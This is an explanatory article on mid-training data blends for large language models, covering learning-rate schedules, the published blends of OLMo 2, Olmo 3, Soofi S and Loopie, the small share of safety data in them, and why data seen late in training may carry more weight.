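# Mid-training data blends: what the last stage of base-model training does for capability and safety

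## What mid-training is and where it fits

Mid-training is a stage of large language model training between general pretraining and post-training. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, but the dataset is smaller and more carefully selected, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero during the stage. The blend is the set of data sources used in mid-training and each source's share of the training text. Since about 2024, developers have used these blends chiefly to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning. Some have also begun to add texts about how an AI system ought to behave, hoping that the model will retain what it learns from them through later training.

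### The order of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The two counts run close together: Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, count 3.90 trillion tokens for 3.48 trillion words in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At each position in a training text the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come, and training tries to lower the average:

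$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A loss of 3.125, for example, means the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among 23 equally likely tokens.

For each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction to move each of the network's weights to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly. The learning rate sets how far. A high rate changes the weights quickly but keeps overshooting, while a low rate lets them settle. The program occasionally saves the weights to disk as a checkpoint. A developer can restart training from a checkpoint with the same data or different data, which is why a long run can be divided into stages.

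Pretraining takes nearly all of the computation. For OLMo 2, it took at least 90%, on data mostly from the web, and mid-training took the remaining 5–10%. Together, the two stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using methods that include supervised fine-tuning (example prompts with the desired responses), preference training (pairs of responses, one marked as better) and reinforcement learning (rewards for outputs that pass some check).

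Microsoft AI (2026) describes this division of labour for its model MAI-Thinking-1. The company kept text written by language models out of pretraining, used mid-training to emphasise science, mathematics and code as a foundation for reinforcement learning, and left the model's manner of responding to post-training. Including safety documents in the mid-training blend departs from this division, because they are meant to shape the model's conduct before it has a role to play.

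### Two learning-rate schedules

Developers change the learning rate during training. Nearly every run begins with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from close to zero to its peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the length of the warmup as the first 1–5% of steps. Two schedules are common after that.

The older one is cosine decay. With $T_w$ for the end of the warmup and $T$ for the end of the schedule, the rate at step $t$ is

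$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_w}{T-T_w}\right)\right)$$

The learning rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle of the run, and slowly again near the end. If the minimum is zero, the rate is half its peak halfway through the run, about 15% of the peak three-quarters of the way through, and about 2% with a tenth of the run left.

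$T$ has to be chosen before training starts. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) trained a very small model (36 million parameters) for four different lengths, from 20 to 80 tokens per parameter. The loss was always lowest with the cosine schedule that reached its minimum exactly when training stopped. A developer who later finds more data cannot simply continue training, because the learning rate has already decayed.

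Their alternative was warmup-stable-decay, in which the learning rate rises, stays at its peak for most of the run, and then falls quickly. The loss improves slowly while the rate is stable, then drops fast during the decay, to the level of the cosine schedule or below it. Hu and colleagues found that a decay over 10% of the tokens was enough, but one over 2.5% was not. The right length varies, though. In *IMU-1* (2026), a report on another small model, a 20% decay matched the cosine schedule at a loss of 3.125, and a 30% decay ended at 3.172. A 10% decay ended at 3.234, worse than no decay (3.188). The 10% result is odd and hard to reconcile with the *MiniCPM* result, so neither 10% nor 20% deserves much weight as a rule.

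A checkpoint from the plateau is still at the full learning rate, so a developer can either keep training it on more data or start the decay from it. The developer can also start several decays from the same checkpoint, each with a different blend, to see which works best. *IMU-1* gives this flexibility as its reason for adopting the schedule.

Data added late in training also meet different learning rates under the two schedules. In the last tenth of a full cosine run, the rate is already close to zero, while data added at the same point in a warmup-stable-decay run get the full rate and then the entire decay. Some runs combine the two approaches. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 followed a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion tokens, left it at 4 trillion, and then went through mid-training with a rate that fell linearly to zero. According to the cosine formula, that decline started at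 a little under a fifth of the peak rate.

When developers change the data blend just as the learning rate starts to decay, it is hard to tell which change lowered the loss. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, describes such a case. Its developers decayed the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 10% of pretraining and, when the decay began, raised high-quality data to 30% of the blend. The loss dropped sharply, which the report attributes to the better data being easier to predict. But Hu and colleagues saw the same kind of drop in experiments that compared only learning-rate schedules, so some of it would presumably have happened anyway. Separating the two causes requires a second run with the same decay and the old data.

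### Where the practice and the name came from

Developers were doing mid-training before it had that name. Walsh and colleagues remark that chaining several stages of next-token training was nothing new, and point to work from 2020. In 2024, developers took up the habit of saving their best data for annealing, the phase when the learning rate falls. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of disclosed recipes by Mo, Shi and colleagues, reports that MiniCPM's developers annealed on 20 billion tokens after a trillion tokens of general training, with instruction and question-answer sets such as UltraChat and Stack Exchange in the blend. It also reports that the annealing for Meta's Llama 3 covered only the last 40 million of about 15 trillion tokens, with extra weight on the best sources. Later annealing phases have often been far longer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes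 one that ran for 400 billion tokens, with benchmark scores rising throughout.

Walsh and colleagues cite two 2024 documents for the term "mid-training". OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), dated 4 April, describes how OpenAI built a case law model for Harvey, a legal tool company, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens and "domain-specific mid-training", which it does not explain. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), by Abdin and colleagues, uses the term for the stage when the phi-3.5 models were trained on more multilingual and long text and their context window grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Because these models came after the original Phi-3, that passage may have been added in a revision. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the word first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, which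 cannot be right if the April announcement already used it.

One passage is about a subject domain, and the other is about languages and length. Neither connects "mid-training" to a falling learning rate, and the term is still used loosely.

### Whether it is a stage of its own

In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the concept "theoretically nebulous" and show that developers use the term for different things: long context in one report, a controlled shift of data in another, and annealing in a third. They define mid-training by its function, as a stage that keeps the next-token objective, strengthens chosen skills with a curated blend, and preserves general ability by including some general data. *OctoThinker* and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) both define it by the amount of computation, which falls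 between that of pretraining and post-training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) define it by position, counting any intermediate phase, and note that practitioners often treat it as just a "cooldown".

Mo and colleagues argue that mid-training is a distinct stage rather than a collection of separate techniques, because its parts depend on one another. A model needs both the right data and a good schedule to benefit much from either.

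A deliberate change of data at some point before post-training separates mid-training from pretraining. The objective is the same in both, and size is not a reliable marker, since 40 million tokens is too few to count as a middle stage beside 15 trillion. Mid-training also need not come late. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the code blend begins at step 6,000 of about 61,000, so "mid-training" fills nine-tenths of the run. For interpreting the evidence, the label matters less than the learning rate when a text was introduced and how much training came after it.

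### Replay and upweighting

Replay data is ordinary data of the kind the model has already seen, mixed into the blend so that the model doesn't forget what it has learned. The 70% of web text that stayed in the MiniLingua decay is replay. Mo and colleagues count 175 billion replayed tokens out of 250 billion in the mid-training of Microsoft's phi-4, which focused mainly on long context.

Liu and colleagues tested whether it is worth keeping general web text in the blend when adding specialised data. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters for 128 billion tokens, starting with general web text and introducing code either at 20% of the blend from 12.6 billion tokens onwards or at 100% from 83 billion onwards. After fine-tuning, the models from the mixed runs did better on code and retained more of their performance on web text. The comparison is confounded by timing, because the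 researchers introduced the pure code much later to avoid repeating data. However, the pure-code runs did worse even though they saw about twice as much code, some 45 billion tokens against 23 billion.

Upweighting means giving a source a larger share of the training tokens than it has in the available pool. If a source has $n$ tokens and gets a share $w$ of an $N$-token stage, the model trains on it $wN/n$ times. Wikipedia, with 3.7 billion tokens, made up 0.1% of the OLMo 2 pretraining mix and 1.4% of one trial mid-training blend. In a 50-billion-token stage, a 1.4% share uses less than a fifth of Wikipedia. In a 300-billion-token stage, it would take 4.2 billion tokens, more than Wikipedia has, so the developer would have to repeat some of the text.

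Since the shares add up to one, anything that rises in the blend pushes something else down, replay included.

### Two practices under one name

People use "mid-training" for two procedures that differ enough to matter.

In the first case, the developer changes the blend while annealing the base model. Training is one continuous run, and the new data are added as the learning rate falls. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a good example. The developers lowered the learning rate from $5\times10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ and raised the concentration of curated data as it fell. They also made two versions of the model, one trained on natural text to the end and one with instruction data added during the decay. Because the versions differ only in this, comparing them helps show what instruction data does in an annealing blend.

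In the second case, someone takes a finished base model and adds another stage of next-token training. The original training usually ended with a learning rate near zero, at which more text would barely change the weights, so the experimenter often raises it again. Common optimizers scale each weight's step using a running average of its past squared gradients, and someone who has only the released weights must rebuild those averages from scratch, normally with a new warmup.

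Tu and colleagues call such a stage mid-training only if it inherits the learning-rate dynamics of pretraining and keeps some of its data. Otherwise they call it continued pretraining, an older name for further training on a special domain. Liu and colleagues treat continued pretraining as the limiting case of mid-training, with no general data, but concede that in practice the two differ mainly in degree and in the schedule. People already use the term without an agreed definition. For example, IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* quotes a researcher who recommends its mid-training recipe to anyone adapting open models to special uses.

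Most safety studies use the extra stage, largely because of access. Outsiders can download a finished base model but cannot rerun a commercial laboratory's annealing, and laboratories are reluctant to risk their main run on an experiment. This choice limits what the results show about annealing blends. An extra stage adds safety documents without displacing mathematics or code, so the results don't show what that displacement would do. The raised learning rate also disturbs weights that had settled, which may make the documents' effect, or the damage to other skills, look larger than it would be in a blend. The finished model has also already been through an annealing blend, often one that its developer has not fully disclosed.

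A positive result from an extra stage still shows that such documents can change a model at that point in training. It doesn't show how much the same documents would do as a few per cent of an annealing blend, and it isn't obvious whether it would overestimate or underestimate that effect. To measure the effect, a researcher can take a checkpoint from before the annealing, since the OLMo 2 release includes thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and run the decay with and without the safety data. This takes more compute than fine-tuning a finished model but far less than training from scratch.

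All of this work raises two questions. The first is what the model loses when one source takes up part of a fixed token budget. A model might refuse more harmful requests but get worse at mathematics, and we can judge whether that trade is worthwhile only by comparing blends at the same number of tokens. The second is whether safety effects survive post-training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes training as a sequence, with mid-training applied to the pretrained model and post-training applied to the result, and judges every choice of method by the final model's score. Safety data need to be tested the same way, because the public normally uses a model that has been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and either step could remove the effects of the blend.

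## What developers put in the blend

Published mid-training blends mostly draw on the same few kinds of text: filtered web pages, code, mathematics, questions with answers, instructions, and reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. They rarely include material labeled as safety data. Few developers publish every source with its token count, so this section relies largely on the Allen Institute for AI's open models and on groups that build from similar data.

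### OLMo 2: a large pool, sampled and averaged

Walsh and colleagues drew the mid-training data for OLMo 2 from Dolmino Mix 1124, a pool of about 843 billion tokens. Filtered web pages make up 752 billion of them. The rest are academic papers (58.6 billion), the FLAN instruction collection (17 billion), mathematics (10.7 billion), Wikipedia and Wikibooks (3.7 billion), and Stack Exchange questions and answers (1.3 billion). Nearly all of the mathematics is synthetic (written by language models). The developers added the mathematics data to fix a weakness that remained after pretraining.

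They drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from this pool, upweighting the curated sources. Without upweighting, a 50-billion-token sample would have included only about 0.6 billion tokens of mathematics.

They also ran the stage several times and averaged the results. The 7-billion-parameter model went through three runs of 50 billion tokens, each with the data in a different random order, and the final weights are the mean of the three. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models the developers made three runs of 100 billion tokens and a fourth of 300 billion, then averaged all four. If the runs start from the same weights $\theta_0$ and run $k$ moves them by $\delta_k$, a plain average of $K$ runs is

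$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k$$

The total of 4.05 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model is slightly misleading because it includes all three of the averaged runs, each of which used at most 50 billion tokens of the blend.

Averaging checkpoints also makes a source's share of the blend harder to define when the runs use different data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token. After pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, its developers trained it for about 100 billion more on several variants of a blend focused on science and reasoning, then averaged the resulting checkpoints. If a developer put safety documents in one of four such variants, the documents would affect only that run's change in weights, and averaging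 would divide that change by four. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so the documents might keep more or less than a quarter of their effect.

### Olmo 3: 24 sources in 100 billion tokens

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful list for the next model in the series, because it covers the blend itself as well as the pool it was drawn from. The blend has 100 billion tokens from 24 sources. Grouped by type, it is about 22.5% selected web text, 20% code, 19% synthetic mathematics, 14% question-answer data, 8% reasoning traces, 6% instructions, 5% text from PDFs (largely scientific) and 5% from a special crawl of science-heavy websites.

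The pool was about twenty times larger than the blend and had very different proportions. Mathematics made up 1% of the pool and 19% of the blend. The developers used all 10.7 billion tokens of the mathematics they had assembled for OLMo 2, but under 2% of the high-quality text available from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Sources they label synthetic make up about 57% of the blend.

Some of this material is closely targeted at particular tests. The developers generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, along with Python solutions and conversations about those solutions. This produced 1.14 billion tokens, about as many as the blend takes from Tulu 3 SFT, the institute's general dataset for supervised fine-tuning.

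A dataset's share of the blend's documents can differ greatly from its share of the tokens. Reddit To Flashcards, a set of multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from Reddit discussions, supplies 101 million of the blend's 236 million documents but only 5.9% of its tokens, because the average item is under 60 tokens long. By contrast, one set of reasoning traces averages about 4,700 tokens per document. A safety set made of short refusals would, like the flashcards, have many examples but few tokens.

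Ettinger and colleagues kept the web and PDF text as replay, to avoid moving too far from the pretraining distribution. They used only web pages in the top tenth by their quality score. In mid-training, they also tried the balance of topics they had optimized for pretraining, but it did no better than the natural balance, so they dropped it as an unnecessary complication.

The developers also reformatted the Tulu 3 examples, separating messages with blank lines instead of the special tokens that post-training usually uses to mark each speaker's turn. In trials with the special tokens, the models kept producing them at test time, and the score on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. Any refusals in the Tulu 3 sample therefore reach the model as plain text, without the tokens that will later mark the assistant's turn.

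After mid-training, the Olmo 3 base models went through another stage to extend the length of text they could handle before they were finished. The smaller model trained on 50 billion tokens in this stage, and the larger one on 100 billion.

### Larger blends from 2026

Some later blends are much larger. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) documents Soofi S, a mixture-of-experts model funded by the German government. After about 20 trillion tokens at a stable learning rate, the developers lowered the rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ over 5 trillion tokens. The curve was still fairly steep at that point, so they continued for another 1.58 trillion tokens at $10^{-5}$. They then tried a final decay to zero, but discarded it because it showed no clear benefit on benchmarks. The annealing blend therefore covers 6.58 trillion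 tokens, a quarter of all the training, compared with under 2% in Olmo 3.

Droste and colleagues report that the Soofi S blend is 36.4% English web text, 16.4% code, 15.3% German, 11.8% reasoning, 8.5% supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, 6.4% academic and encyclopedic text and 5.2% mathematics. Their detailed list divides SFT and reasoning data differently, with 927 billion tokens of SFT-style data and 353 billion of reasoning data. By either count, the two together make up about 20% of the blend. The comparable share is 29% in the annealing blend of Nemotron 3 Nano, the NVIDIA model whose architecture Soofi S copies, if one adds the figures Droste and colleagues report for reasoning, code instructions and general instructions.

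The model had already seen much of this data. Instruction and reasoning data made up about 14% of the first phase. Judging by the names in the two source lists, nearly 60% of the annealing pool comes from sources the developers had used earlier, though often with fewer repetitions than before. They write that they lowered the weight of repeated sources or replaced them with fresh ones so that annealing would add new signal.

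After annealing, Soofi S trained on another 100 billion tokens to handle texts up to a million tokens long. About 73% of the pool for that stage was SFT-style data, so the base model finished its training mostly on instructions and worked answers, before post-training began.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blend that leans further towards instruction and reasoning data. The paper introduces Loopie, a pair of models that run each layer twice. The second stage of their base training uses a pool of 1.26 trillion tokens: 27.8% SFT-style data, 21.9% specialised synthetic data, 20.7% code, 17.6% web text that a model has rephrased, 10% mathematics and 2% ordinary high-quality web text. The first two categories make up about half of the pool, but not all of that half is instructions or reasoning, because the specialised set also contains synthetic textbooks and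 encyclopedia articles.

Gao and colleagues put their best data last and call this stage "annealing", although they keep the learning rate at its peak throughout. They do this because they think a decaying rate weakens the effect of data that arrives late. Droste and colleagues also put their best data last, but they take nearly the opposite view, that a falling rate consolidates valuable data most effectively.

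| Model | Report | Tokens in the stage | Instruction and reasoning data | General web and document text (replay) | Safety source named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Walsh and colleagues | 50, 100 or 300 billion per run | 2% of the pool, upweighted in the samples | 97% of the pool | No |
| Olmo 3 | Ettinger and colleagues | 100 billion per run | 14% | 32% | No, though Tulu 3 SFT may include some |
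| Soofi S | Droste and colleagues | 6.58 trillion | 20% | 43%, English only | Yes, 0.06 billion tokens |
| Loopie | Gao and colleagues | 1.26 trillion | up to 50% | 20%, mostly rephrased by a model | No |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because developers categorize the same kind of text differently. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC collection includes question-answer pairs that a model made from web pages. Ettinger and colleagues count the pairs they use as question-answer data, while Droste and colleagues count about 700 billion tokens of such pairs as web text. Counting those tokens as question-answer data would lower the web share of Soofi S by 11 percentage points. Replay is just as hard to define, because a page that a model has rephrased covers familiar subjects but may not preserve the style or range of the original web.

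### How much of it concerns safety

Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v1, an NVIDIA dataset in the Soofi S blend, is the only safety source named in any of these four lists. It has about 30 million tokens and the developers used it twice, so it contributes about 60 million tokens to a pool of 6.3 trillion, or about 0.001%. The dataset's token count is approximate because it comes from a public description and Droste and colleagues round it to the nearest 10 million.

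At this share, about one token in every 105,000 comes from the safety set. Each training step for Soofi S processed about 25 million tokens, with all sources mixed evenly, so an average step included about 240 safety tokens, perhaps one short exchange. The same blend has 3.3 billion tokens of paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, 55 times as many as the safety set. Droste and colleagues disclose that they included those questions ten times and that a contamination incident affected four of the question sets.

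The blend contains at least sixty million tokens of safety content. Its general instruction sets may also contain refusals and warnings that can't be identified from the source names.

The amount of safety data in Olmo 3's blend is easier to bound than to estimate. Refusals are most likely to be in Tulu 3 SFT, which supplies 1.1 billion tokens, or 1.1% of the blend, so this source can't contribute more safety data than that. Assuming for illustration that a tenth of its tokens concern safety, they would come to 110 million tokens, or 0.11% of the blend. That would be over 100 times the share in Soofi S but less than twice the number of tokens. Whether the share or the absolute number matters more for later behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer could change which blend looks better supplied with safety data.

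The published version of Tulu 3 SFT is not enough to determine the proportion of safety data, because Ettinger and colleagues sampled from an expanded set that includes examples the Tulu 3 team created and then filtered out. Those examples could raise or lower the proportion. Counting examples rather than tokens would also be misleading, and would probably overstate the proportion, because refusals tend to be shorter than worked solutions in mathematics.

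Gao and colleagues describe the SFT-style part of the Loopie blend as science, academic questions, code, mathematics and reasoning. Neither that list nor the list of sources in OLMo 2's pool includes a safety source. General web text may still teach a model something about how AI systems behave, since people write a great deal about them. Source lists can't measure this because they record where a text came from and how long it is, but not whether it is about AI.

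A blend can affect safety even if it contains no safety material. Almost all examples in instruction and question-answer sets show a request followed by a competent answer. Training on billions of tokens of that pattern could make a base model readier to comply with any request, including harmful ones, but it could also make the model better at following an instruction to be careful. We can't tell from the blend's composition which effect is larger.

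### Safety scores on either side of the stage

The obvious way to find out how mid-training affects safety is to test the model before and after it. The scores that developers used to choose between blends don't provide this comparison. Ettinger and colleagues tested five rounds of candidate blends for Olmo 3 and compared the resulting base models in six areas: science questions, other multiple-choice questions, questions that call for a written answer, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. They also put the models through quick supervised fine-tuning and reported one average over their post-training tests. A single average would hide a change in safety even if one of the tests measured it.

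Droste and colleagues chose the German part of their data with a separate experiment. They trained a small model, based on a 1.7-billion-parameter recipe, for 100 billion tokens on each of twelve candidate mixtures, then ranked the mixtures by how well the model predicted text and answered questions in English and German. None of these four scores measures safety. The English sources stayed the same in all twelve runs, so the experiment could not show what the instruction data contributed.

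A blend that made the model more compliant with harmful requests could therefore have won either comparison. The developers may test the finished assistant for safety, but post-training has also changed the model by then, so a good score doesn't show whether the blend helped or later training repaired damage it had done.

Outsiders can run the missing comparison. The Allen Institute released the Olmo 3 weights from the end of each stage, along with intermediate checkpoints, and Liu, Ranjan and colleagues did the same for every major stage of Instella-MoE. The simplest audit would give the checkpoints from before and after mid-training the same harmful requests and compare their attack success rates, the share of requests each model complies with.

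That simple version would be hard to interpret. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a dangerous question with three more questions, as if continuing a web page, and a tester would count that as a failure to comply. After mid-training on instructions, the same model might answer, and the attack success rate would rise because the model had become better at answering any question. Giving both checkpoints the same short round of supervised fine-tuning before the test would reduce this problem, if the fine-tuning is light enough not to erase the difference between them.

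The learning rate is a second confound. Only the later checkpoint has been annealed, so an auditor would also want to anneal the earlier one on web text alone. Ettinger and colleagues already use such web-only controls to judge what individual sources add to capability. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, mid-training consisted of two parallel runs on 512 processors each and took about a day and a half, including merging and evaluation. At the developers' assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, one more full-scale run would cost about $37,000. A well-funded safety group could afford that, and it is a small fraction of the $2.75 million that the developers estimate for the whole model.

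Such an audit would measure the effect of the entire blend. Isolating the effect of the safety examples would again require running the stage twice, once with them and once without. They make up such a tiny share of these blends that their effect might well be too small to detect.

### Shared sources and missing recipes

The recipes are similar partly because developers borrow from one another. All seven sources in the Loopie blend come from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. NVIDIA datasets also supply about 59% of the Soofi S annealing pool, and another 6% comes from the pool that the Allen Institute released with Olmo 3. Olmo 3 in turn uses Nemotron question-answer pairs and reasoning traces. Several blends contain a large share of code and synthetic mathematics, but because they share sources, they aren't independent evidence that this is the best choice. The developers may have used what was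 good, free and already in the right format.

The same dependence affects safety. If the maker of a popular instruction set adds refusals or leaves them out, that choice affects every model trained on the set, though the models' developers may never have considered it. A safety set that is easy to download and mix in could spread the same way. The one example named so far contains 30 million tokens.

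A published recipe shows that one blend produced an acceptable model, but not how the model would have turned out with half the code or twice the instructions. Developers also change several things at once. For example, loss dropped sharply when Soofi S began annealing, and Droste and colleagues credit the new data, but the learning rate started to fall at the same moment. The sharp drop in MiniLingua's loss is just as ambiguous.

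The sample is also unrepresentative. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues note that the makers of the leading proprietary models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, keep their training data private. Most developers who release weights disclose their data only in part or not at all. The complete lists come from smaller models whose makers aim for openness and good benchmark scores. A laboratory with a large safety staff could be adding far more safety material at this stage, or none, and the public record would not show it.

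## Why data seen last may count for more

Developers who save their best data for the end of base training disagree about whether the learning rate should fall when those data arrive. The Soofi S and Loopie teams, for example, take opposite sides, and each side has a theory and some experiments to support it. A falling learning rate removes noise from the weights but also makes each update smaller. Late data have an advantage under either schedule because little training follows that could overwrite what the model learned from them.

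### Noise

Each training update takes its direction from the gradient of the loss on one batch. Part of the gradient would be much the same for any batch and leads to steady improvement. The rest is noise from the particular texts in the batch. The training program can't separate the two, so it multiplies both by the learning rate.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce from one hillside to the other but travel downstream quickly. At a low rate they stay close to the river and travel slowly. Lowering the rate at the end lets them settle to the valley floor, so the loss drops fast, although most of the progress downstream had already happened. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected loss after $k$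 steps is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k]\approx L_{\text{river}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\Big)+c\,\eta_k$$

The first term is the loss on the valley floor, which depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. The second is the extra loss from bouncing, which is proportional to the current rate. This would explain why a warmup-stable-decay run looks mediocre until the decay begins.

The proof assumes a straight river, noise that only pushes sideways, and plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive optimizers that developers use. But some direct evidence supports the picture. Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, then continued for 5 billion more, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. When they blended the weights from the start and end of the constant-rate stretch, the loss dipped in between, as it would between two points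 on opposite hillsides. Between the start and end of the decay, it fell smoothly.

They also built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. Cities where nearly everyone has the same name corresponded to flat directions in the loss, and cities with varied names to steep ones. They conjecture that real models learn facts mostly while the learning rate is high, and learn to spread probability sensibly over uncertain continuations as it decays. If so, a blend full of new facts would need a high learning rate for at least part of the stage.

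If the noise account is right, annealing should help even when the data stay the same. Walsh and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by annealing the checkpoint from the end of pretraining for 50 billion tokens on the old pretraining mix. Its average on the core tasks of OLMES, a benchmark suite from the Allen Institute, rose from 69.6 to 74.0. The best new blend they tried at that point reached 75.7, so about 70% of the improvement came without any new data. Annealing on the old mix did not improve the mathematics score, however. On a sample of 200 school problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the score went from 28.5 to 27.0, a difference of three questions, while a blend with better web text and mathematics raised it to 52.0.

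Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that lowering the learning rate to zero also helps a lot when the data doesn't change. They compared two 610-million-parameter models, one whose learning rate fell linearly to zero and one whose rate fell only to a tenth of its peak. The first had a lower loss after 80 training tokens per parameter than the second had after 200. They attribute this to the longer decline, which averages over more updates and so cancels more of the noise.

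Noise reduction therefore explains much of why a model improves during annealing, but not why the training data from that stage should matter more than earlier data.

### Recency

The obvious reason is that a model forgets, and it has had less time to forget what it read last. AdamW, the most common optimizer, gives this idea an exact form. At every step it shrinks the existing weights slightly, which is called weight decay, and then adds the new update. With weight decay $\lambda$, the final weights are a running average of all the updates, in which update $i$ has the share

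$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The share is larger if the learning rate was high at step $i$, and every later step reduces it.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested whether measuring how well models retain their training data can show where to place data in a run. They ran finished models over their own training batches in the original order and plotted the loss, which dips where the models retained the data best. They then trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, putting 5 billion tokens of a code-rich blend into a different tenth of the run each time. Under each of three learning-rate schedules, the models predicted code best when the blend came at the lowest part of the curve.

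The best place for the code wasn't always the end of training. One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the best place was before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell rapidly after it. With a linear decline to zero, the curve turned up again near the end, so the best place was slightly before the last steps. The running average also needed a correction, because early updates had less lasting influence than their shares of the average implied. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to later changes in the weights, which leave old updates poorly suited to the current ones.

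Keeping the learning rate constant separates the effect of recency from that of step size more clearly. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs in which a model pretrained on web text was trained further on a mixture of web text and a fixed amount of mathematics. At a constant rate, the summed learning rate on the mathematics is the same wherever the mathematics is placed, but the loss on mathematics was still lowest when all the mathematics came last, with no web text mixed in.

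The paper's theoretical model connects this result to noise. During web training, noise disturbs weights that matter only for mathematics, and web text provides no gradient to correct them. Only mathematics data can correct them, and at a constant learning rate it removes the most accumulated noise when it comes last.

### Smaller updates

*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues against decay. An update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so lowering the rate shrinks the useful part of each update along with the noise. A developer who saves the best data for the end therefore uses it when each batch has the least effect.

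Researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from the lowest quality score to the highest. At a constant learning rate, sorting led to a clearly lower validation loss than shuffling did. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, most of this advantage disappeared, and it shrank further with a longer decay or a lower final learning rate.

One proposed remedy is to stop the learning rate's decay at about a third of its peak. The other is to keep the rate constant and average the last six checkpoints, which cancels noise without shrinking the updates. A model trained on sorted data with averaging scored 50.95 across eight benchmarks, against 50.56 for one trained on shuffled data with an ordinary decay. The reported gain from using both remedies together is 1.64 points.

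The gains are smaller for ordinary annealing blends, which don't seem to lose much from the decay. In a two-phase experiment meant to resemble mid-training, averaging raised the score from 47.49 to 48.69, but only when the researchers sorted the data within both phases. Most developers shuffle each phase. With both phases shuffled, replacing the decay with averaging gained 0.22 points, and sorting only the second phase gained nothing.

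The learning rate when new data arrive may matter more than how late they arrive. *Index SLM Technical Report* compares cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the curated data gave the best score, 38.10. Under the cosine schedule, the curated data made the score slightly worse. The developers conjecture that a model needs time to adapt to a change of data, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this, but they had not yet tested the idea.

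### How much the last stage can weigh

A simple example shows how recency and step size pull against each other. Suppose a developer trains at a constant rate $\eta$ for 3,950 billion tokens, then lowers the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion. The average rate in the last stage is half the peak, so its share of the summed learning rate is

$$\frac{50\times\tfrac{1}{2}\eta}{3950\,\eta+50\times\tfrac{1}{2}\eta}=\frac{25}{3975}\approx 0.63\%$$

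The last stage holds 1.25% of the tokens. Measured by step size, each of these tokens counts half as much as an earlier one, so if the data have an outsized effect, the cause must be recency, lower noise or data quality.

A plain sum of updates gives every step equal weight, but weight decay shrinks the contribution of earlier steps. OLMo 2 7B used batches of about 4.2 million tokens, a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and a weight decay of 0.1. At the peak rate, each step shrinks the existing weights by 0.003%, so an update fades to 37% of its original size after about 140 billion tokens. With these settings, the running-average formula gives the last 50 billion tokens about 16% of the total weight, compared with 30% if the learning rate had stayed at its peak. Weight decay therefore multiplies the last stage's influence many times over, even though the falling learning rate cuts that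 influence by about half.

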